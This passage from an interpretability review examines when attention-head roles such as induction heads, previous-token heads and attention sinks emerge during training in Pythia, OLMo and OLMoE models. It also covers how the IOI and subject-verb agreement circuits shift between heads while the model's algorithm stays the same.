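Li (2026), in *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint*, tracked previous-token attention across 22 public checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. In both models, the previous-token attention score stayed near 0.01 for the first half-billion tokens, then rose to 0.37 at step 512 and 0.95 at step 1,000. Induction heads and in-context learning followed within the same window, which Li places between 1 and 4 billion tokens. Li reports one score per checkpoint but doesn't specify whether it tracks the same head throughout or the highest-scoring head at each checkpoint.

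Most of the rise falls between steps 512 and 1,000, where there is no public checkpoint. With 2,097,152 tokens per step, this gap is

$$(1{,}000 - 512) \times 2{,}097{,}152 \approx 1.02 \text{ billion tokens.}$$

Suppose a role counts as present once its score passes 0.5. One run might reach that score at step 520, after 1.09 billion tokens, and another at step 990, after 2.08 billion. The second run needed almost twice as much text, but in the public checkpoints the role would be missing at step 512 and present at step 1,000 for both runs. The date "about 2 billion tokens" also comes from this gap between checkpoints. It is Pythia's first checkpoint after the gap, so a head that formed at 1.2 billion tokens would appear to emerge at 2.1 billion.

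Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M both scored 0.37 at step 512, in the middle of a steep rise, when a small difference in timing would have produced a large difference in score. The equal scores therefore suggest that the two models were closer in timing than the dates alone could establish. But both models had processed identical batches up to that step, so the match may reflect the shared text. Comparing PolyPythias seeds at step 512 would test common timing more precisely than correlating whole trajectories, because the order of the text differs between those runs.

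Li also looked for signs of the role in the weights. Pythia's rotary embeddings let a head treat a token before the current one differently from a token after it, and Li measured how much of each head's query-key interaction depends on this difference. In each model, Li took the head that was the main previous-token head at the end of training and ranked it on this measure against all the others at every checkpoint. It was at the 3rd or 4th percentile at step 512 and between the 90th and 99th by step 1,000. Before downloading any checkpoint, Li had registered the question of whether the future previous-token head could be identified in advance from the weights, and the answer was no.

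The weights of the other heads kept changing for much longer. For a typical head, a related measure of how directional the query-key matrix is starts at about 0.61, the value for a random matrix. Between 4 and 300 billion tokens, this typical value fell to 0.395 in one model and 0.453 in the other, while the previous-token heads kept theirs. The previous-token heads' weights therefore look distinctive at the end of training partly because the other heads changed long after the role had emerged.

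### Three models with a billion parameters

Xu compared Pythia-1B with two models from outside the Pythia family. OLMo-1B is an ordinary (dense) transformer, and OLMoE-1B-7B is a mixture-of-experts model. Each OLMoE layer contains 64 alternative MLPs, and each token uses eight of them. Pythia-1B trained on 300 billion tokens, OLMo on about 3 trillion and OLMoE on about 5 trillion.

Xu tested for induction heads using 2,000 sequences of random tokens in which a pair A B occurs once and A then occurs again. A head's selectivity is its attention from the second A to B divided by its typical attention to other positions. A head with a selectivity of at least 50 counts as an induction head. By this test, Pythia-1B first had three induction heads after about 6 billion training tokens, OLMo after 23 billion and OLMoE after 20 billion.

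These numbers are upper limits on when induction emerges, so they don't show that it emerges at very different times in different models. For Pythia-1B, the main analysis has no checkpoint between 1.1 and 6.3 billion tokens. In a separate check at step 1,000, or 2.1 billion tokens, Xu found a head with a selectivity of 125, well over the threshold. That is consistent with the date from Tigges and colleagues. OLMo already had two of its three final induction heads at 10 billion tokens. For OLMoE, the earliest checkpoint its developers published is at 20 billion tokens, so induction heads could have formed at any time before then.

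A milestone based on the number of heads measures when a role has become widespread, which can be much later than when it first emerges. Xu also recorded when each model first had at least 30 previous-token heads, using a lower selectivity threshold of 30. OLMo reached this milestone at 117 billion tokens, long after its induction heads appeared. Since an induction head normally relies on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, OLMo probably had a few previous-token heads early on, which were enough for induction, and acquired the rest later.

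Xu also dated attention sinks, the heads that attend mainly to the start of the text. Sinks became common in all three models, but on very different schedules:

- In Pythia-1B, sinks made up 10.9% of all heads at 6 billion tokens, 46.1% at 80 billion and 57.8% at the end.
- In OLMo, the share was 7.4% at 117 billion tokens and 70.3% at the next checkpoint, 264 billion. It levelled off at 80.9%.
- In OLMoE, the share rose from 3.5% at 20 billion tokens to 42.2% at 104 billion and then more slowly to 75.8%.

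Sinks also appeared first in the middle layers, and very late or never in layers near the input. None of the three models had a sink in its first two layers at any checkpoint, and OLMoE's third layer had none until about 2.5 trillion tokens into training. Xu suggests, but did not test, that a sink is useful only after earlier layers have mixed information from several tokens into the residual stream.

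Xu concludes from these dates that the formation of induction heads and the spread of sinks are separate events, since in OLMo and OLMoE half the heads became sinks 10 to 20 times later than induction emerged. Writing each date as an interval between two checkpoints shows more clearly how firm this conclusion is.

| Event | Model | Last checkpoint before | First checkpoint after | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
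| Previous-token score above 0.5 | Pythia-160M, 410M | 1.1 billion | 2.1 billion | Li |
| First induction head | Pythia-1B | 1.1 billion | 2.1 billion | Xu |
| Three induction heads | OLMo-1B | 10 billion | 23 billion | Xu |
| Three induction heads | OLMoE-1B-7B | none published | 20 billion | Xu |
| Half of all heads are sinks | Pythia-1B | 80 billion | 300 billion | Xu |
| Half of all heads are sinks | OLMo-1B | 117 billion | 264 billion | Xu |
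| Half of all heads are sinks | OLMoE-1B-7B | 104 billion | 419 billion | Xu |

For OLMo, the ratio between the two dates is somewhere between 5 (117 divided by 23) and 26 (264 divided by 10). For OLMoE it is at least 5. The order of these milestones is therefore clear, although the exact ratio is not. The sink milestone also has a much higher threshold, since it requires half of the model's heads and the induction milestone requires only three. If 10% of heads is enough to say that sinks have emerged, OLMoE reached that point at 41 billion tokens, only one checkpoint after its induction heads appeared, and Pythia-1B reached both milestones at the same checkpoint.

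Xu attributes the different schedules for sinks to the training data and the architecture, but this remains a guess because there is only one run of each model. Xu acknowledges that another seed might follow a different trajectory. Still, the findings suggest that the close agreement within the Pythia family may not extend to every role or model family.

Even for a single head, the date at which its role appears depends on the measurement. Xu followed head (4,4), the strongest induction head in the finished Pythia-1B, and measured the number of independent directions in which its output varied from one text to another. That number rose from 2.6 to 27 between 0.13 and 0.54 billion tokens. The head's selectivity for induction was still only 3.9 at 1.1 billion tokens and reached 172 at 6.3 billion, so its output became varied well before it passed the test for an induction head. In all ten final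 induction heads that Xu examined across the three models, output variety rose either before selectivity or at the same checkpoint.

### A checkpoint every 100 steps

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, found the public checkpoints too far apart to track induction heads forming, so they trained Pythia-14M again and saved it every 100 steps for the first 20,000 steps. This gave them 200 checkpoints where the public model has about 30. Four of them, at steps 600, 700, 800 and 900, fall between the public checkpoints at steps 512 and 1,000. The new run used the Pile in a different order and on different hardware, so it is a separate training run rather than a more detailed record of the original.

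Lee and colleagues tested the heads on sequences of random tokens whose second half repeats the first. The induction scores of the heads that became induction heads rose together, while the other heads stayed inactive. The researchers compared these scores with the influence between tokens, which they measured by making many small changes to each checkpoint's weights and recording whether the model's losses on two tokens rose and fell together. When two losses move together, the model probably uses the same mechanism for both tokens. This influence increased suddenly between repeated tokens from different sequences, just after the induction scores began to rise, but stayed low between tokens that were not repeats.

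The more closely spaced checkpoints confirm that induction heads emerge in a distinct stretch of training, and that the abrupt rise in earlier studies was not simply an effect of widely spaced checkpoints. Lee and colleagues plot the rise but don't state the step at which it starts, so their run doesn't give a more exact date to compare with 2 billion tokens. On the public Pythia-14M checkpoints, the influence between induction tokens in ordinary text began to change as early as step 128, after about 0.27 billion tokens. Here too, a measure other than the attention pattern gives an earlier date.

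One densely saved run also can't show how much the timing of induction-head formation varies between runs. In a separate 3-million-parameter model, Lee and colleagues made induction heads form earlier or later by giving repeated text extra weight for 500 steps, so the timing responds to the training data. The PolyPythias runs vary the order of the text, but like the original models they have no checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000, so it is still unknown whether ordinary reshuffling of the Pile shifts the timing by 50 steps or by 400.

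## Heads change while the algorithm stays: indirect object identification in Pythia

Pythia-160M learns the IOI task within the first few billion tokens and can still do it after 300 billion, but some of the heads involved change during training. Tigges and colleagues tracked these changes and concluded that the model's algorithm, meaning the sequence of roles that leads to the right name, stays the same while different heads fill those roles. Convergent functional pressure predicts this pattern within a single run. The strength of the evidence depends on how they found the circuits and how they decided that two circuits use the same algorithm.

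### A circuit for every checkpoint

Wang and colleagues worked out the circuit in GPT-2 small by hand. Tigges and colleagues needed 3,696 circuits, one for each combination of 154 checkpoints, six models and four tasks. The tasks were IOI, greater-than, a pronoun task ("So Paul is such a good cook, isn't" should continue with "he") and subject-verb agreement ("The keys on the cabinet" should continue with "are"). Patching every connection, or edge, separately takes more runs as models get larger, so Tigges and colleagues used edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which estimates the importance of every edge in a fixed number of passes.

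EAP-IG starts from a clean prompt and a corrupted twin with a different right answer. It records the signal $a_e$ that each edge carries on both prompts. It then moves the input from the corrupted prompt $x^0$ toward the clean one in $K$ equal steps, which is possible because the model represents tokens as vectors. At each step it computes a gradient, which shows how strongly the task score $M$ would respond to a small change in the edge's signal. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, write the resulting importance score in this form:

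$$I(e) = \left(a_e^{\text{clean}} - a_e^{\text{corrupt}}\right) \cdot \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \frac{\partial M(x^k)}{\partial a_e}$$

An edge scores highly if its signal differs between the two prompts and the answer depends on that signal. An older version of the method used a single gradient, so it could miss an edge whose signal starts to affect the answer only partway between the prompts.

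After averaging the scores over all prompts, Tigges and colleagues ranked the edges by absolute score and searched for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance. They used binary search over sizes from one edge to 5% of the model's edges, trying fewer edges when a circuit passed and more when it failed. This method is guaranteed to find the smallest passing circuit only if adding edges never lowers performance. Some edges push toward the wrong answer, so the search may settle on a larger circuit than necessary, and the circuit's size may jump between checkpoints for that reason alone.

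### Heads that lose their role

Tigges and colleagues then plotted up to five of the strongest heads for each role in Pythia-160M. Head (4,6) became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one at about 30 billion. With 2,097,152 tokens per step, those dates correspond to

$$\frac{4 \times 10^9}{2{,}097{,}152} \approx 1{,}900 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{30 \times 10^9}{2{,}097{,}152} \approx 14{,}300 \text{ steps.}$$

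The head therefore held the role for about 12,400 of the run's 143,000 steps, or 9% of training. It would not appear among the name movers in a study of the finished model, but a study that stopped at step 10,000 might treat it as a permanent part of the circuit.

The main successor head, (5,9), kept its role much longer but lost it toward the end of training, just as (11,0) became a stronger successor head. The model's performance on the tasks stayed steady. Tigges and colleagues suggest that self-repair, in which other parts of the model compensate for a lost one, may help explain this, but they did not test it. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) reports that the leading heads for subject-verb agreement also change during training.

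The tests behind these two cases use the heads' weights and ignore where the heads attend. For the name-mover test, Tigges and colleagues took the model's early representation of a name, passed it through a head's value and output matrices, and converted the result into logits. The copy score is how often the same name ranked among the top five tokens. It measures what the head would write if it attended entirely to that name. The successor test similarly measures how often a head's weights favour "4" over other candidates when the input is "3".

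A high copy score therefore doesn't show that a head picks out the right name. S-inhibition heads can steer a name mover only from an earlier layer, so any that steer (4,6) must be in layers 0 to 3, along with the heads that supply them with information. Such a compact circuit is possible, but (4,6) may instead have copied whichever name it attended to, without being steered by S-inhibition heads.

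The role's sudden end could mean that the weights of head (4,6) changed so that it stopped copying names. Alternatively, if the plot includes only heads in the current circuit, as the comparison between models did, the head may have dropped out of the circuit while its weights changed little. The choice of prompts can change which heads are in the circuit, but it should not change the copy score much.

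### Three links and a ratio

To find out whether the algorithm changed along with the heads, Tigges and colleagues first analysed the IOI circuit in the finished Pythia-160M. They worked backward from the output with path patching. The circuit has three links:

| Sending heads | Receiving component | What they contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Induction and duplicate-token heads | S-inhibition heads | Information about the repeated name |
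| S-inhibition heads | Name movers | A signal that shifts attention toward the right name |
| Name movers and copy-suppression heads | The model's output | A higher logit for the right name, a lower one for the wrong name |

This resembles the circuit in GPT-2 small, with two differences. First, Pythia-160M's circuit, unlike those of the larger Pythia models, has no duplicate-token heads, so its induction heads have to supply the information about repetition. Second, the copy-suppression heads in GPT-2 small hurt performance by lowering the logit of the right name. In Pythia, both names are already strong candidates by the time these heads act, and the heads mainly suppress the one that occurs more often, which is the wrong one.

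At each later checkpoint, Tigges and colleagues identified the heads for each role again and calculated how much of each link they accounted for. Suppose $e_h$ is the change in the logit difference when path patching alters only what head $h$ sends to the receiving component. The score for a link is then

$$\frac{\sum_{h \in \text{known roles}} |e_h|}{\sum_{h \in \text{all heads}} |e_h|}$$

For example, suppose a name mover has an effect of 1.2 on the link to the output, a copy-suppression head 0.9, and two unclassified heads 0.5 and 0.4. The heads with known roles account for 2.1 of the total 3.0, so the score is 70%. If the model switched to a method that used other kinds of heads, the unclassified heads would account for more of the total and the score would fall. If one name mover replaced another, the score would stay the same. The score can therefore distinguish a change of heads from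 a change of algorithm, as long as the new algorithm uses heads that fail the tests for the known roles.

Tigges and colleagues calculated the three ratios for five models, from 160M to 2.8B. They used every checkpoint after all the roles had appeared for Pythia-160M, and about a third of the checkpoints for the larger models. The ratios were generally above 50%, and the ratio for the link to the output was above 70%. They remained stable throughout training and did not shift sharply in any model when individual heads changed roles. The name-mover role therefore persisted after the loss of (4,6), a head that had seemed to perform it.

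Even at a score just above 50%, heads with no known role account for almost half of a link's effect. The criteria for the known roles are also loose. A head needs a copy score of only 10% to count as a name mover, so one whose score fell from 90% to 15% would still count. Induction heads need an above-average induction score, confirmed by inspecting their attention patterns. The test for S-inhibition heads is stricter. Removing the positional part of their signal must lower the logit difference, reduce the name movers' attention to the right name and increase their attention to the wrong one.

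A ratio can also stay high while the balance between roles changes. In the example, the score would still be 70% if the name mover's effect fell from 1.2 to 0.3 while the copy-suppression head's rose from 0.9 to 1.8. The model would have gone from mostly promoting the right name to mostly suppressing the wrong one. The score for the link between S-inhibition heads and name movers might not show the change either, because it is a share of the effect that passes through the name movers, however small that effect becomes.

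The ratios support the fairly general claim that the same kinds of heads remain the main contributors at each stage. They don't show that the model uses those heads in the same proportions, or that two models with similar ratios have identical circuits. Ratios can be high despite differences such as the missing duplicate-token heads in Pythia-160M.

### How much the circuits overlap

Tigges and colleagues also compared the lists of components in the circuits, without regard to what each component does. They used Jaccard similarity, the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in either:

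$$J(C_1, C_2) = \frac{|C_1 \cap C_2|}{|C_1 \cup C_2|}$$

If two circuits each have 20 heads and share 15, they contain 25 different heads in total, and their similarity is $15/25 = 0.6$. Replacing a quarter of a circuit's heads therefore lowers the similarity from 1 to 0.6. Adding heads also lowers it. If a circuit grows from 20 heads to 30 and keeps all the original ones, the similarity is 0.67.

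The study compared each checkpoint's circuit with those at earlier checkpoints, then smoothed the results by giving the current value and the preceding one equal weight. A sudden drop from 0.9 to 0.3 would appear as 0.6, so the smoothed curves understate abrupt changes. Even after smoothing, the curves for Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M fluctuated more than those for larger models, which also had higher average similarity. Circuits for the pronoun task changed considerably even late in training.

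In a separate comparison, circuits grew more similar to the final circuit over training, but components continued to enter and leave at every checkpoint. When edges were weighted, similarity changed more smoothly and stayed high toward the end. If the weights reflect importance, much of the turnover involves edges near the cutoff, which contribute relatively little.

Larger models also had larger circuits. The correlation between model size and the average number of components was 0.72 for IOI and for subject-verb agreement, 0.9 for greater-than and 0.6 for the pronoun task. Tigges and colleagues take this to mean that more heads share each role in larger models, so the individual heads don't become more specialised. But with only six model sizes, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level, and only the greater-than correlation does. Within a model, circuit size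 sometimes stayed constant and sometimes fluctuated widely, with no clear pattern.

Other evidence complicates the claim that larger models have steadier circuits. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) reports that induction heads kept their role throughout training in a model with only 14 million parameters. Bayat Makou and colleagues also found that circuits with different connections can perform the same computation, so a low Jaccard similarity does not show that a model has changed its method.

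### How much of the turnover comes from the search

Tigges and colleagues ran a new search at every checkpoint, so some of the difference between successive circuits may be noise from the search rather than a change in the model.

Wu and colleagues measured this kind of variation for EAP-IG in four models, including Pythia-160M and Pythia-2.8B, on IOI, greater-than and subject-verb agreement. For each task they drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from a set of about 10,000 and compared the circuits. They attribute some of the disagreement to the scoring formula, which weights every gradient equally even when an edge's signal changes mostly in one part of the path between the prompts. Weighting each gradient by how much the signal changes at that step gave circuits that reproduced the model's behaviour about as well as those from EAP-IG. These circuits also agreed with each other at least as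 well, and often better, so some of the variation under EAP-IG comes from the method.

Tigges and colleagues used only 70 prompts to find their IOI circuits, though they note that larger sets did not give significantly better results. With independent prompts, the random error in an edge's average score is $\sqrt{1{,}000/70} \approx 3.8$ times as large for 70 prompts as for 1,000. Using the same 70 prompts at every checkpoint would cancel part of this error in comparisons between checkpoints, since prompts that inflate an edge's score at one checkpoint would also inflate it at the others. Edges close to the cutoff could still enter or leave the circuit after a small change in the weights.

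Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, traced the instability to variation between prompts. In GPT-2 small, an edge's effect on IOI varied widely from prompt to prompt even when they measured it exactly instead of estimating it with gradients, so the average depends on which prompts a study includes. They also repeated the whole search on 100 resampled datasets, for GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, and obtained substantially different circuits. They recommend that researchers report such measures of stability with every circuit.

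Part of the variation reflects real differences in how a model handles different sentences. Wu and colleagues extracted a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts and found that the circuits clustered by sentence template, including for IOI in Pythia-160M. A single IOI circuit is therefore an average over several template-specific circuits. If the model's handling of one template changed between two checkpoints, the averaged circuit could gain or lose heads even though the model handled the other templates as before.

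These problems affect the Jaccard results and the circuit sizes most. They affect the three ratios less, because Tigges and colleagues calculated those with path patching on all of the model's attention heads, whether or not EAP-IG had selected them. The claim that the algorithm is stable is therefore better supported than any precise estimate of how fast the heads turn over.

Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) also partly checked the role labels in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*. They re-examined the 14 heads in the Pythia-160M circuit, which Tigges and colleagues had sorted into seven groups. Head (2,6) was labelled a "previous-token head", but on 150 texts from the Pile it attended most strongly to the preceding token in only 42% of cases. The label may describe the head's behaviour better on IOI prompts than on ordinary text. None of the three ratios measures previous-token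 heads directly, so a wrong label here would not change them.

Haklay and colleagues also swapped weights between pairs of heads in the circuit and measured how much the model's predictions changed. Swapping two heads that do the same job should change little. They summarised the results with a silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when heads are more interchangeable within their group than across groups. The published groups in Pythia-160M scored 0.10, compared with −0.24 for random groups and 0.21 for the published groups in GPT-2 small. The roles in Pythia-160M therefore correspond to a real but not sharp division among its heads.

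### Before the circuit forms

The three ratios begin only once every role is present. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) covers the period just before that and shows that Pythia models go through a stage in which they prefer the wrong name. At step 2,000, Pythia-160M gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one on only 31.7% of prompts, where chance is 50%. The average logit difference was −0.75, compared with 3.79 at the end of training. The model's general ability to predict text kept improving during this stage.

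To find the cause, Dahiya and Blondin looked for heads whose removal helped the model, using one set of prompts to select them and another to test them. In Pythia-160M, 21 of the 144 heads passed an initial screening and were then ranked on separate prompts. Replacing the selected heads' output at the last token with an average over prompts without a repeated name raised the logit difference by 0.80. Dahiya and Blondin also changed the name that these heads read at its first mention. The heads' contribution shifted toward the substituted name, which showed that they were copying a name and, at this stage, copying the wrong one.

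Dahiya and Blondin then identified the head that does most to lower the wrong name's logit in the finished model, (8,9), and traced it back through training. Combined with the dates for (4,6), their measurements give this timeline for Pythia-160M:

| Training step | Tokens | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1,900 | 4 billion | (4,6) becomes a name mover | Tigges and colleagues |
| 2,000 | 4.2 billion | Accuracy reaches its lowest point; (8,9) gives the second mention of the wrong name 0.9% of its attention | Dahiya and Blondin |
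| 3,000 | 6.3 billion | Accuracy begins to recover; (8,9) gives that mention 85% of its attention | Dahiya and Blondin |
| About 14,300 | 30 billion | (4,6) stops being a name mover | Tigges and colleagues |
| 143,000 | 300 billion | (8,9) gives that mention 93% of its attention | Dahiya and Blondin |

Head (4,6) began copying at about the point in training when copying did the most harm. A head can pass the name-mover test even if it copies the wrong name, so the appearance of name movers doesn't mean that the IOI algorithm is in place.

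When Dahiya and Blondin transplanted the final weights of head (8,9) into the model at step 2,000, the logit difference rose from −0.75 to 0.85, about 35% of the way to its final value. In the finished model, replacing the head's output with an average lowered the logit difference by 2.66 out of 3.79. The model still ranked the right name higher on 78% of prompts, so other components can usually produce the right answer without this head.

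The early stage falls before the period that Tigges and colleagues tested, so it is compatible with a stable algorithm after the circuit has formed. However, the direct effect of (8,9) on the wrong name's logit kept growing after the recovery, from −1.3 at step 3,000 to −6.2 at the end. That head's share of the circuit's total effect may have grown too, or the other heads may have strengthened at the same rate. The ratio for the output link doesn't show which happened, because it combines name movers with copy-suppression heads. Reporting the two types of head separately would show whether the model came to rely more on suppression.

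Tigges and colleagues are cautious about generalizing their conclusion. They tested simple tasks that small models can learn, and more complex tasks may allow several algorithms that a model could switch between. They applied the full three-link analysis only to IOI. All the models came from the Pythia family, with one run per size and a shared data order. Dahiya and Blondin examined nine additional 160M models and found the early preference for the wrong name in all of them. The failure before the circuit forms is therefore repeatable, but they did not apply the three-link test to those runs, so it remains unknown whether the later algorithm is equally stable in them.

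## How a role passes from one head to another, and when it stays

In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues followed the attention heads involved in subject-verb agreement through ten runs of Pythia-410M, each with a different random seed, and also studied Pythia-1B. They used sentences like "The key to the cabinet", which should continue with "is", and "The keys to the cabinet", which should continue with "are". The model predicts the verb at the last token, three tokens after the subject, so attention heads have to carry the subject's number (singular or plural) there.

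### Necessity and sufficiency

Yao and colleagues worked with pairs of sentences that differ only in the subject's number. One sentence is the base $b$, with correct verb $v_b$, and the other is the source $s$, with correct verb $v_s$. The agreement gap is the average, over many pairs, of

$$G = \log \frac{p(v_b)}{p(v_s)}$$

$G^b$ is the model's gap on the base sentences, and $G^s$ is its gap on the source sentences. If $G^b$ is 3, the right verb is typically $e^3 \approx 20$ times as probable as the wrong one. $G^s$ should be negative, because $v_s$ is the right verb for the source sentences.

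Necessity is the share of the gap that disappears under mean ablation:

$$\text{Nec} = \frac{G^b - G^{\text{ablated}}}{G^b}$$

If ablating a head lowers the gap from 3 to 0.6, its necessity is $(3 - 0.6)/3 = 0.8$.

Sufficiency measures what happens when the head's output on the base sentence is replaced with its output on the source sentence:

$$\text{Suff} = \frac{G^b - G^{\text{swapped}}}{G^b - G^s}$$

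Suppose the gap is 3 on the base sentences and −3 on the source sentences, and the swap changes the base gap from 3 to −1.2. The sufficiency is then $4.2/6 = 0.7$. A swap that only cancels the model's preference, leaving a gap of 0, would score 0.5. A score above 0.5 means that this one head's signal makes the model favour the wrong verb.

Yao and colleagues ranked heads by the lower of the two scores, so a head has to do well on both to rank highly.

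### From layer 15 to layer 13 in Pythia-1B

Up to step 512, the models gave the singular verb a higher probability whether the subject was singular or plural. A pair counts as correct only if the model gets both sentences right, so accuracy was below 2%. By step 2,000, the ten Pythia-410M seeds had a median accuracy of 96.9%, with a range of 88.5% to 100%. By the end of training, median accuracy had fallen to 91.7%, while the median gap had barely changed, from 3.35 to 3.39. Pythia-1B's accuracy fell from 99.0% to 94.8%, and its gap rose slightly, from 3.21 to 3.48.

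The heads behind this steady performance did change. The table gives the lower of necessity and sufficiency for the three main heads in Pythia-1B.

| Training step | (15,7) | (15,2) | (13,7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 42.5% | 48.4% | under 1.7% |
| 2,000 | 49.4% | 30.7% | under 3.5% |
| 5,000 | 51.2% | 24.2% | 11.5% |
| 8,000 | 42.8% | 18.0% | 21.6% |
| 18,000 | 24.5% | 15.1% | 41.1% |
| 50,000 | 8.5% | 13.9% | 54.9% |
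| 143,000 | 3.9% | 14.2% | 67.1% |

The role moved gradually, and for thousands of steps the old and new heads performed it together, which may be why the model never lost the ability. In Pythia-160M, by contrast, head (4,6) stopped being a name mover quite suddenly.

The new head, (15,7), is in the last layer of Pythia-1B. Because Pythia's heads and MLPs run in parallel, no MLP can process its output, which goes directly into the prediction. The output of (13,7), however, first passes through layers 14 and 15, where Yao and colleagues found neurons that convert the number signal into a preference for particular verbs.

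The two heads also read from different tokens. Almost all of (15,7)'s effect came from its attention to the subject. The same was true of (13,7) at step 5,000, but by the end of training its attention to the preposition ("to") had about half the effect of its attention to the subject. Earlier heads must have copied the subject's number to the preposition.

The model still stores the grammatical number at the subject, carries it forward and chooses a verb. But the finished model has an extra source of information and an extra processing stage. A test that only checked whether some head still carried the number would miss both changes.

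### The neurons stay while the head changes

Yao and colleagues also looked at the MLP neurons that encode grammatical number at the subject. They estimated the contribution of each of Pythia-1B's roughly 131,000 MLP neurons by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the agreement gap. They then looked for the smallest set of top-ranked neurons with at least 50% necessity and 50% sufficiency.

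In Pythia-1B this set shrank from 555 neurons at step 2,000 to 42 at step 8,000 and 21 at step 18,000. It then grew to 41 before ending at 31. All 21 neurons from step 18,000 were already in the set at step 8,000, and 18 of them were still in it at the end. Head (13,7) overtook (15,7) over the same period, so the main neurons stayed largely the same when the head changed.

To find out which head each neuron relied on, Yao and colleagues changed the neuron's activation twice, once normally and once while blocking its effect through a particular head. The part of the effect that disappeared had passed through that head. They did this for the 32 top-ranked neurons at each of three tokens. Early in training, most of the neurons acted through head (15,7). Later they acted through both (15,7) and (13,7), and by the end mainly through (13,7).

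A neuron can begin to act through a different head even if its output stays the same. For example, if head (13,7) learns to read the number signal from a neuron in layer 9 and head (15,7) stops relying on it, the neuron acts through (13,7) instead of (15,7).

Yao and colleagues then reduced the final circuit by hand to (13,7) and 18 neurons. Ten of the neurons respond to plural subjects and stay near zero for singular ones. The other eight act at the last token, where three promote the right verb and five suppress it. This circuit has a necessity of 78% and a sufficiency of 83%, and it does nearly as well on 80 sentences from Wikipedia. Its sufficiency drops to 42% when an adverb comes before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often". The circuit is also incomplete, because (15,2), which is outside it, still carries part of the signal.

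### Ten seeds of Pythia-410M

The other runs show how far the Pythia-1B result generalises. Each percentage in the table is again the lower of necessity and sufficiency, this time for the leading head.

| Run | Neurons, step 2,000 | Neurons, end | Leading head, step 2,000 | Leading head, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 0 | 766 | 12 | (22,11), 69.9% | (22,11), 65.2% |
| Seed 1 | 462 | 6 | (19,15), 89.9% | (19,15), 80.7% |
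| Seed 2 | 345 | 48 | (23,10), 49.4% | (21,9), 33.9% |
| Seed 3 | 491 | 30 | (23,11), 55.6% | (23,0), 52.5% |
| Seed 4 | 446 | 255 | (17,8), 93.7% | (22,6), 71.3% |
| Seed 5 | 477 | 29 | (20,15), 80.4% | (20,15), 87.6% |
| Seed 6 | 569 | 8 | (21,6), 42.1% | (22,4), 56.2% |
| Seed 7 | 473 | 14 | (17,3), 68.6% | (17,3), 50.9% |
| Seed 8 | 467 | 14 | (22,7), 85.0% | (16,13), 48.6% |
| Seed 9 | 472 | 58 | (23,1), 58.6% | (16,14), 32.4% |
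| Pythia-1B | 555 | 31 | (15,7), 49.4% | (13,7), 67.1% |

No run has the same top three heads at steps 2,000 and 143,000, but the third-ranked head often does very little, and small changes among such weak heads are enough to alter the top three. In Pythia-1B, the third-ranked head scored 7.2% at step 2,000 and 6.4% at the end. The top-ranked head is a better guide to turnover, and it stayed the same in four of the ten seeds.

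Training loss spiked in seeds 3 and 4, which may be why their leading heads changed. The leader also changed in four of the other eight runs. These eight runs suggest that a dominant head is harder to displace. The early leader kept its place in four of the five runs where it scored above 65%, but lost it in all three where it scored below 60%. The exception was seed 8, where the early leader scored 85.0% but was replaced by a head six layers earlier.

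Yao and colleagues found no predictable direction in these moves. The role moved to an earlier layer in three seeds, as it did in Pythia-1B, and to a later layer in two. However, four of the eleven runs began with a leader in the last layer, where no MLP can process its output, and in three of those the role later moved to an earlier layer. This would make sense if training favours heads whose output later neurons can still use, but four runs are too few to establish that.

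The shrinking of the neuron set is more consistent than the movement of the heads. In the eight seeds without a loss spike, the median number of neurons fell from about 473 to 14. The neurons that remained in the set at every checkpoint after step 8,000 made up a median of 85% of each seed's smallest set. There are exceptions here too:

- In seeds 2 and 9 the set shrank to fewer than 25 neurons and then at least doubled, without any loss spike.
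- In seed 5 the set shrank late, with 311 neurons left at step 8,000.
- In seed 3 none of the 12 neurons from step 50,000 were in the final set of 30. The loss spike at around step 83,000 seems to have replaced the neurons without harming agreement.
- In seed 4 the spike came at around step 123,000 and damaged agreement itself. The model relearned the task, but its final set had 255 neurons, only one of them from the 35 at step 50,000.

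The counts are approximate because Yao and colleagues tested set sizes only at powers of two and interpolated between them. The result also depends on the threshold. With a threshold of 70% instead of 50%, the count for Pythia-1B rises again at the end of training. They don't explain why the circuit shrinks, but they suggest that a diffuse early circuit forms partly by chance from helpful features, then serves as a scaffold for a more specialised one.

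### Induction heads that keep their role

In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) found much more continuity among induction heads, though in an unusual kind of model. They began with a four-layer transformer and, at intervals, duplicated the four middle layers until it had 36. Each copy started with the original's weights and then trained independently. The finished model has 3 billion parameters and 576 heads.

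Kapl and colleagues scored every head for induction on repeated sequences of random tokens. They then traced the twelve heads with the highest final scores back through the duplications. Ten of the twelve descend from two heads in the starting model, (2,9) and (2,10), which already had high scores before the first duplication. The other two descend from heads that scored low at first and learned induction later.

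The duplication pattern gives a rough picture of what happened to every copy of the early heads, which tracing back from the top twelve heads does not show. Nine of the final 36 layers descend from layer 2, so (2,9) and (2,10) have 18 descendants, counting the originals. Ten of the 18 are in the top twelve. The other eight have not necessarily lost the role, since the original (2,10) is one of them and still scores highly.

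A head that has learned induction can therefore keep the role when it is copied to another depth and surrounded by new layers. The growth steps disrupted the induction scores, which soon recovered. But the copies inherited the role through their weights rather than learning it independently, and Kapl and colleagues trained only one seed of each model. Ablating a large share of the induction heads reduced few-shot performance more in the grown model than in an ordinary 36-layer model trained on the same data.

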